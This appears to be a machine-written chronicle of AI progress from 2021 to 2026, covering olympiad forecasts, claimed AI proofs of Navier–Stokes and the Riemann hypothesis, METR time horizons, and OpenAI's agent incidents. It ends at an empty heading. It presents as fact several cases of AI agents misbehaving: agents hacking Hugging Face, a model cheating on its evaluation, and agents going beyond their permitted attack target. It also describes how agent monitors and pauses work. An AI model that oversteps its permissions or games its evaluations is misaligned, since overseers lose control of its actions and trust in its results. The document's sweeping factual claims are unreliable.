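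Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had put the probability of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano agreed with a reader that this was too strong, since neither man had thought about the question for long.

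Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also forecast olympiad gold. The table includes the probabilities that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave to its happening by 2025:

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | over 16% | under 2.6 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Christiano | under 8% | over 3.6 |
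| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |

By the one-in-ten rule, the medal was a capability surprise for everyone in the table except Yudkowsky, who had rated it about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. Christiano's forecast was close to that of the tournament's experts, so his error was not unique to alignment researchers. He also had less evidence than they did, because he published his forecast four months before Minerva's score on the MATH benchmark, while the tournament ran until months after it.

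People who kept revising their forecasts had much less reason to be surprised. Before the 2025 contest, the market on the bet stood at 45 percent, a surprisal of only 1.2 bits.

### Five problems out of six

The main reason for the higher odds was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six olympiad problems, finishing one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into formal language, and the system took up to three days on some. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold. Epoch also gave a 60 percent chance that at least one general language model would solve three or more problems.

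The 2025 medals went to language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. OpenAI said its experimental model had worked from the official problem statements, under the human time limits and without tools or internet access. Three former medalists graded each of its proofs and had to agree on the score. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several approaches in parallel. Google had trained the model further on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and general hints. The olympiad's graders marked this model's proofs.

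Terence Tao warned that the conditions of such a test can change the result enormously. A team of average contestants might look like medalists if they had more time, could submit only the best of many attempts, or could withdraw quietly after failing. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His warning is a good reason not to rank the two systems against each other or against the students, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could do the problems, since two companies succeeded independently and the organizers certified one of the results.

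Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the 2021 forecasts on MATH, a much easier test than the olympiad. Wei recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

### How much the medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result was nearly useless as a measure of progress because of the problems that happened to come up. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team:

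| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | How the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Replaced a short geometric insight with long algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same direct route as people |
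| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Five of the 2025 problems were therefore easier than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was harder than any it had solved. A system only slightly better than its predecessors would have gotten the same score as a much better one. Epoch AI did find the reliability new. The models had one submission per problem and produced five complete proofs, in a form that no program could check for them.

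The argument about difficulty is convincing, but it compares the medal with what people knew in mid-2025. Christiano and the tournament's forecasters made their predictions in 2022, when the best language models still struggled with much simpler contests. Epoch AI's conclusion also fits poorly with its own forecast, which gave only a 5 percent chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Both models solved Problem 3, so the forecast, taken literally, has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Problem 3 was unusually easy in 2025, which explains much of the surprise, but Epoch AI had still expected language models to fail this test.

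Reliability may also matter more than the problems' difficulty. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had developed new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks, on which the first reasoning models had improved less. If developers can train a model to meet a standard that only experts can judge, they can apply the same approach to law or AI research. OpenAI published too little for outsiders to tell how widely its techniques would apply.

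Christiano's other forecast held up, since no AI solved the hardest problem in 2025. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, normally the hardest, in 2024. But under Christiano's terms, Problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as happened that year, and AlphaProof failed to solve Problem 3. He correctly expected original combinatorics problems to be difficult for machines, but he was wrong about how soon AI would handle the rest. The system that did so was not the traditional theorem prover he had worried about.

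By January 2026, expectations had shifted. Cotra put AI solving the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad at the low end of her predictions for the year, which she later scored on Planned Obsolescence.

### Whether Christiano changed his mind

Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI outpaces people's ability to respond, from 30 percent to 50. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered a medal twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

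Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He suspected his forecast was biased, both because people tend to overestimate how difficult tasks are in their own field and because Yudkowsky had picked the question on which the two of them disagreed most. Christiano later confirmed that an AI had won gold, and the market resolved that December.

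He does not seem to have published new probabilities. In the comments on another wager, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, readers asked him whether he had updated, and he did not answer. His plan is good evidence of how significant he thought in 2022 that a medal would be, but not that he later changed his mind. He may have done much of his updating before July 2025, as AlphaProof and the reasoning models made gold more likely.

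Christiano's reason for expecting a harder takeoff also only partly fits the result. He thought a medal would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling. A small team at OpenAI did succeed with a new technique, but its work built on general reasoning models whose contest scores had been rising for a year. Christiano had also warned that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving.

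In the same comment thread, participants disagreed about what olympiad skill implies. One, apparently Christiano, thought that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, but that the gap was not very large for AI. He thought an AI that could win gold might do transformative research if it had suitable training data and 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms. Others expected AI to become extremely good at mathematics but remain incompetent at most real tasks, just as AlphaGo Zero was extremely good only at Go. The next year and a half produced strong evidence about AI's ability to do mathematical research, but much less about its other abilities.

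### Navier–Stokes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. One of the other six concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u* and pressure *p*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* = −(*u* · ∇)*u* − ∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

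The first term on the right describes the flow carrying itself along, which can concentrate motion into a smaller and smaller region. The term with the viscosity *ν* describes friction, which spreads the motion out, and *f* is any outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or whether friction always prevents this.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force drives it. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), a vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and the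 proof establishes the two in which smooth solutions do not always exist.

OpenAI had started only a week earlier. After hearing rumors on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, it set an unreleased model to work on all six. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000 at once, which sent each other 2.7 million messages. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours. Work on that problem alone produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million novels, and cost millions of dollars. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

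The rumors came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the pair had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and said he got no answer. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

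This dispute affects how much we can learn about AI from the proof. Even if no ideas leaked, people who hear a rumor that someone has solved a problem learn that it is worth spending millions of dollars on. The agents still found and checked a complete proof in four days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, which needs no outside force. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the function

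*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

extended to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself does not converge. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from a simple set at the negative even numbers, every point where *ζ* equals zero has real part 1/2. These points control how the prime numbers are distributed. If *π*(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

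|*π*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8*π*

for all *x* above 2,657, where the *π* on the right is the usual constant. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million.

Alpöge played a larger role than the people who launched OpenAI's agents. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day.

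Nobody has yet explained the proof in a way people can follow. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians valued such problems because they expected a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Epoch AI had looked for this kind of creativity in the olympiad proofs and not found it. The Riemann proof may contain it, but mathematicians will have to work to find it.

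### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025, soon after the olympiad. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20 percent by 2030, and 60 percent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

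The more optimistic forecasters often cited the olympiad medals and a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so in a year to a year and a half. Others cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Pessimists argued that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Hassabis had the timing nearly right, although a rival company solved one first.

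The 10 percent forecast is hard to score because a solution counts only when the Clay Institute accepts it, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute, noticed that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. He therefore gave 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. An expert who had applied the rule would have gone almost as low for 2027, so many of those at 10 percent were probably forecasting when a proof would appear, not when the institute would accept it. The question is still open if read literally, but if it is read as being about the proof itself, the Navier–Stokes result was a capability surprise of at least 3.3 bits for the median expert.

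Other forecasts had similar problems. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. A 2025 market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 31 percent chance to 2025 through 2029. Spread evenly over those five years, that is about 12 percent for 2025 and 2026 combined, just outside the one-in-ten rule.

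OpenAI's staff were apparently surprised as well. Brown said of the six problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." He said this afterward, and surprise made the company's model look more impressive.

The Riemann hypothesis has a clearer forecast. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters on the panel, who already knew about Navier–Stokes, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The proof therefore just meets the one-in-ten rule, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

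No alignment researcher is known to have recorded a low probability for either result. Such forecasts are rare, and the olympiad one exists only because two people who disagreed about something else wanted a way to test their disagreement.

### Who reacted

Mathematicians reacted most strongly to these results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that they were divided over Navier–Stokes and that some warned AI could damage their field. They were concerned about credit, understanding and the future of their profession.

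Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of enriched uranium. He called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it as such in advance. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives that claim little support. In the book, an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve the problem, but Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead a powerful AI to seize resources, not proposing the proof as a test of whether an AI was dangerous.

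Williams raised the opposite possibility, that the skill needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. An AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding. If improving a model is mostly mathematical optimization, a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may also speed up the development of its successors. The proof would be weaker evidence of this if AI research depends more on slow experiments and on judging which ideas are worth trying.

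No researchers appear to have given the olympiad medal or either proof as their reason for starting or expanding a safety agenda. That was mostly reasonable for the medal, because it posed no danger and research on supervising models whose work people struggle to check was already under way. The medal did give that research a good test case, because experts can agree on whether a proof is valid even when no program can check it.

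In 2026, Lean made it possible to trust a 17-million-line argument that nobody had read, as long as people checked that the final statement was really the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of the announcement, that formal proof does not make human scrutiny redundant. Safety researchers could use the same method for software, where a developer can sometimes state exactly what a program must never do. It doesn't help with a request such as "give good medical advice", because nobody knows how to write that as a theorem.

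The Navier–Stokes effort also exposed a gap in safety rules that apply only when a company releases a model. OpenAI began training the model in late August and within days was running as many as 10,000 agents internally. Tests tied to public release would have come too late to catch a dangerous ability in those agents. Requiring such tests before any large internal use would have been proportionate, and would have cost a small fraction of the millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on the proof.

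## Tool use and long autonomous tasks, 2021 to 2026

The AI agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours could exchange messages and check proofs by computer. A language model only produces text, so it needs software around it, often called a scaffold, that turns some of the text into actions like these.

The prompt lists the available tools and explains how to call them. Suppose a model has a calculator and someone asks what 1,247 chairs cost at $38 each. The model writes `calculator(1247 * 38)`. The scaffold detects the call, stops the model, does the multiplication and adds the result, 47386, to the prompt. The model then continues from the longer text and states the answer. Its parameters don't change, just as in few-shot learning. If the scaffold repeats this cycle many times, with tools such as a web browser or a terminal, the model becomes an agent.

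### Browsers, code and screens

OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from December 2021, answered questions by searching the web. It wrote commands to search, follow links and quote passages, and a text-only browser carried them out. OpenAI trained it on about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task, then on people's comparisons of answers. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. The team warned that even following links can have side effects. They thought GPT-3 was far too weak to exploit this, but expected the risk to grow as models improved.

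In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method that needed no extra training. They gave Google's PaLM one or two examples that alternated between a line of reasoning, an action and its result. In a text game about household chores, PaLM completed 71 percent of the tasks with the best prompt, compared with 37 percent for an agent trained specially for the game.

Meta's Toolformer (February 2023) learned mostly from its own experiments. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran them. Meta kept a call only if seeing the result made the next words easier to predict:

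loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

In the sentence "They sold 840 tickets at $15 each and raised $12,600," a calculator call just before the total passes the test because it makes the total much easier to predict, while a call that looks up today's date does not pass. Meta then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in.

Computer use works the same way, except that the scaffold sends the model screenshots and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic released a version of Claude with this ability in October 2024. It scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks on which people score about 72 percent.

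Coding agents improved quickly too. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects. The best model solved about 2 percent of them in 2023. The next year, a Princeton team raised GPT-4's score from about 1 percent to 12.5 percent by letting it search, edit and run the code instead of writing a fix in one attempt. The model was essentially the same, so nearly all of the gain came from the scaffold.

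### Emergent or trained in?

The basic ability to call tools seems to have emerged from predicting text. ReAct needed only a couple of examples, and Meta found that tools barely helped its smallest models but did help those with about 775 million parameters or more. Anthropic reported surprise at how quickly Claude generalized after training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor.

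Skill at long tasks comes much more from training. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. It found no speed-up on a fourth test, in which models cannot use outside tools, but cautioned that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed a change. The pattern still fits the view that developers trained this skill deliberately and so had some control over when it appeared.

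### The time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR, an independent testing organization, proposed a common scale based on human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

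The measurement starts with people. Suppose three skilled engineers finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. It then runs an agent on the task six times. After doing this for tasks of many lengths, METR fits a curve for the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people a time *t*. One way to write the curve is

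chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent. With a horizon of 2 hours and a *k* of 0.9, the curve gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Chance the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
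| 8 hours | 22% |

The same agent has an 80 percent horizon of only about 26 minutes, which is more relevant than the 2-hour figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

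The time a task takes people is a useful measure of its difficulty for AI models because it predicts well whether they will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that models could solve nearly every task that took people a few minutes, and that they struggled more with combining actions into long sequences than with the individual steps.

### How fast horizons grew

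In the original analysis, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024. METR's January 2026 revision of the measure gave a similar figure, 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
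|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The later figures are much less certain. METR (2026) acknowledged in its January revision that it was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

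In November METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was still becoming more difficult. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's new estimate for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon was three doublings beyond that of Opus 4.5, and Astra arrived about ten months later. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, this would have taken 21 months, so Astra was about 11 months ahead of that trend. It was only about 3 months ahead of the trend of one doubling every 4.3 months.

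### Criticisms of the measure

Several statisticians and bloggers have reanalyzed METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth during 2025 more impressive, because models had already passed the easier range.

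*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times people took to complete METR's tasks, which METR treats as exact even when only a few people attempted a task. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because tasks that some people fail are harder than they look from the successful times alone. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, unless METR used stronger engineers for its harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out.

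A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. They have clear instructions and a computer can grade them, while real jobs depend on earlier conversations and vague standards. METR accepts this, and says its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are closer to a new hire's times than to those of someone who already knows the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart online as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

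Evidence from inside OpenAI supports the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how its own researchers used coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated these rates of completion without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
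| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Astra succeeded half the time on METR tasks about 40 hours long. On real work at OpenAI, agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, so the time horizon in practice was at least ten times shorter. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

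Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated an even larger gap at the 80 percent success level. Extrapolating from general benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. That comparison exaggerates the problem. If 15 percent of real work requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can complete only 85 percent, so an agent must complete 94 percent of the possible ones to reach 80 percent overall.

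Other tests on real work have had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's horizon is best read as a measure of what agents can do on well-defined work that a computer can check. This includes many valuable tasks and some dangerous ones, such as breaking into a computer system, which has a clear test of success.

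### Whether it was a surprise

AI Digest's 2025 survey is the best record of what people expected from agents. Its 421 respondents made their forecasts around the start of that year. RE-Bench, one of the tests in the survey, contains machine-learning research problems on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench with human-checked problems.

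| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The RE-Bench forecast was almost exact, although the result came from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have done better. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on OSWorld, but they correctly predicted large increases on both within a year. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so good short-term forecasts did not depend on having the right long-term view.

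These medians show no sign of a capability surprise. Some alignment researchers were prepared for faster progress. Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments that the best model's horizon could reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, and Greenblatt concluded that there had been no very large jumps that year.

Progress in 2026 was harder to predict. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours falls near the forecast's 80th percentile, for a surprisal of about 2.3 bits. The forecast clearly missed, but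 the result doesn't meet the one-in-ten rule, and the interval around any estimate this high is very wide.

The respondents who forecast the scores did not foresee everything the scores would lead to. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", and a 65 percent chance that it would raise its rating for model autonomy. Both happened. They were not asked whether an agent would leave its assigned task and break into another organization's computers.

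Steady doubling makes such gaps in planning more serious over time. Going from 1 hour to 2 adds one hour of work that a supervisor might need to check, while going from 20 hours to 40 adds 20. A company that relies on people to review each result can keep up for several doublings and then fall far behind within months, even though the doubling rate stays the same.

### Testing agents and AI researchers

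In 2022, before agents had caused any known serious harm, METR began testing whether models could act independently. It expanded these tests as agents improved. METR (2025) called its assessment of GPT-5 a big step forward because the assessment addressed whether that model or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control. Such an assessment uses information from inside the company as well as test scores. METR said this work had inspired it to offer risk assessments across the industry.

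A second group of tests measures whether AI can do AI research. If it can, each model could speed up the development of the next, and safety researchers would have less time to keep up. RE-Bench was an early example, and METR has since run similar tests before major releases. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it showed poor judgment about what to measure and which information mattered.

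METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, at tasks a computer can check. But judgment remained a weakness across the industry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, the best newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

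In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, where AI help should be most effective.

The best estimate for a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz argues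 that a simple extrapolation puts self-sustaining improvement less than a year away. METR's tests of judgment are a good reason to doubt that the extrapolation will hold. However, readers can't check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In OpenAI's own October figures, agents finished only about a third of 4-to-8-hour tasks unaided, which suggests that the intern still needs a lot of help.

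These tests were rightly introduced before any known harm from automated research. They are weaker as safeguards because no agreed test result would require a company to slow down.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

OpenAI changed the rules for its agents after the agents had caused harm. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

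The first slowdown was partly preventive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would delay Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. According to SmarterX, early evidence suggested that Astra might reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

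Under rules that OpenAI announced on August 18, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The monitors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any readable reasoning (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI expected monitoring to require about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is a lot for a company competing on speed.

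An agent that works several times faster than a person can still do a lot in an hour. OpenAI paused its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter rules. Frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before its staff begin using a research model, which addresses the gap that the Navier–Stokes effort exposed.

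These changes count as a shift in safety work because they followed the incidents and OpenAI cited the incidents as a reason. They also addressed the danger well. Other companies did less to slow down. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing frontier models.

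OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48 percent of cases, and Astra in none. The improvement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about new problems because OpenAI designed the test itself, for a problem it already knew about.

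OpenAI could have built such a test much earlier. Researchers had known since at least the hide-and-seek experiments that trained agents find strategies their designers never intended, and WebGPT's developers had warned in 2021 about giving models access to the web. Evaluators had spent years measuring how long a task an agent could finish, but had given less attention to whether it would stay within its instructions when it could not finish. This became an urgent concern as soon as agents could work for hours with access to real systems, and the published trend had shown roughly when that would happen.

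## Finding and exploiting software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Hacking suits AI agents because a program can check whether an attack worked. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, mainly because of its hacking skills. They used it to find and fix flaws in important software under Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

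An attacker first has to find a flaw, a mistake in a program's code such as a missing check on user input. The attacker then has to exploit the flaw, which means using it to do something the program's owner never allowed, such as taking control of the machine. Many flaws only let an attacker crash the program, and turning a flaw into a reliable attack has usually taken a specialist. Better discovery helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can often fix a flaw without building an attack, so better exploitation mostly helps attackers.

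### Exploiting flaws

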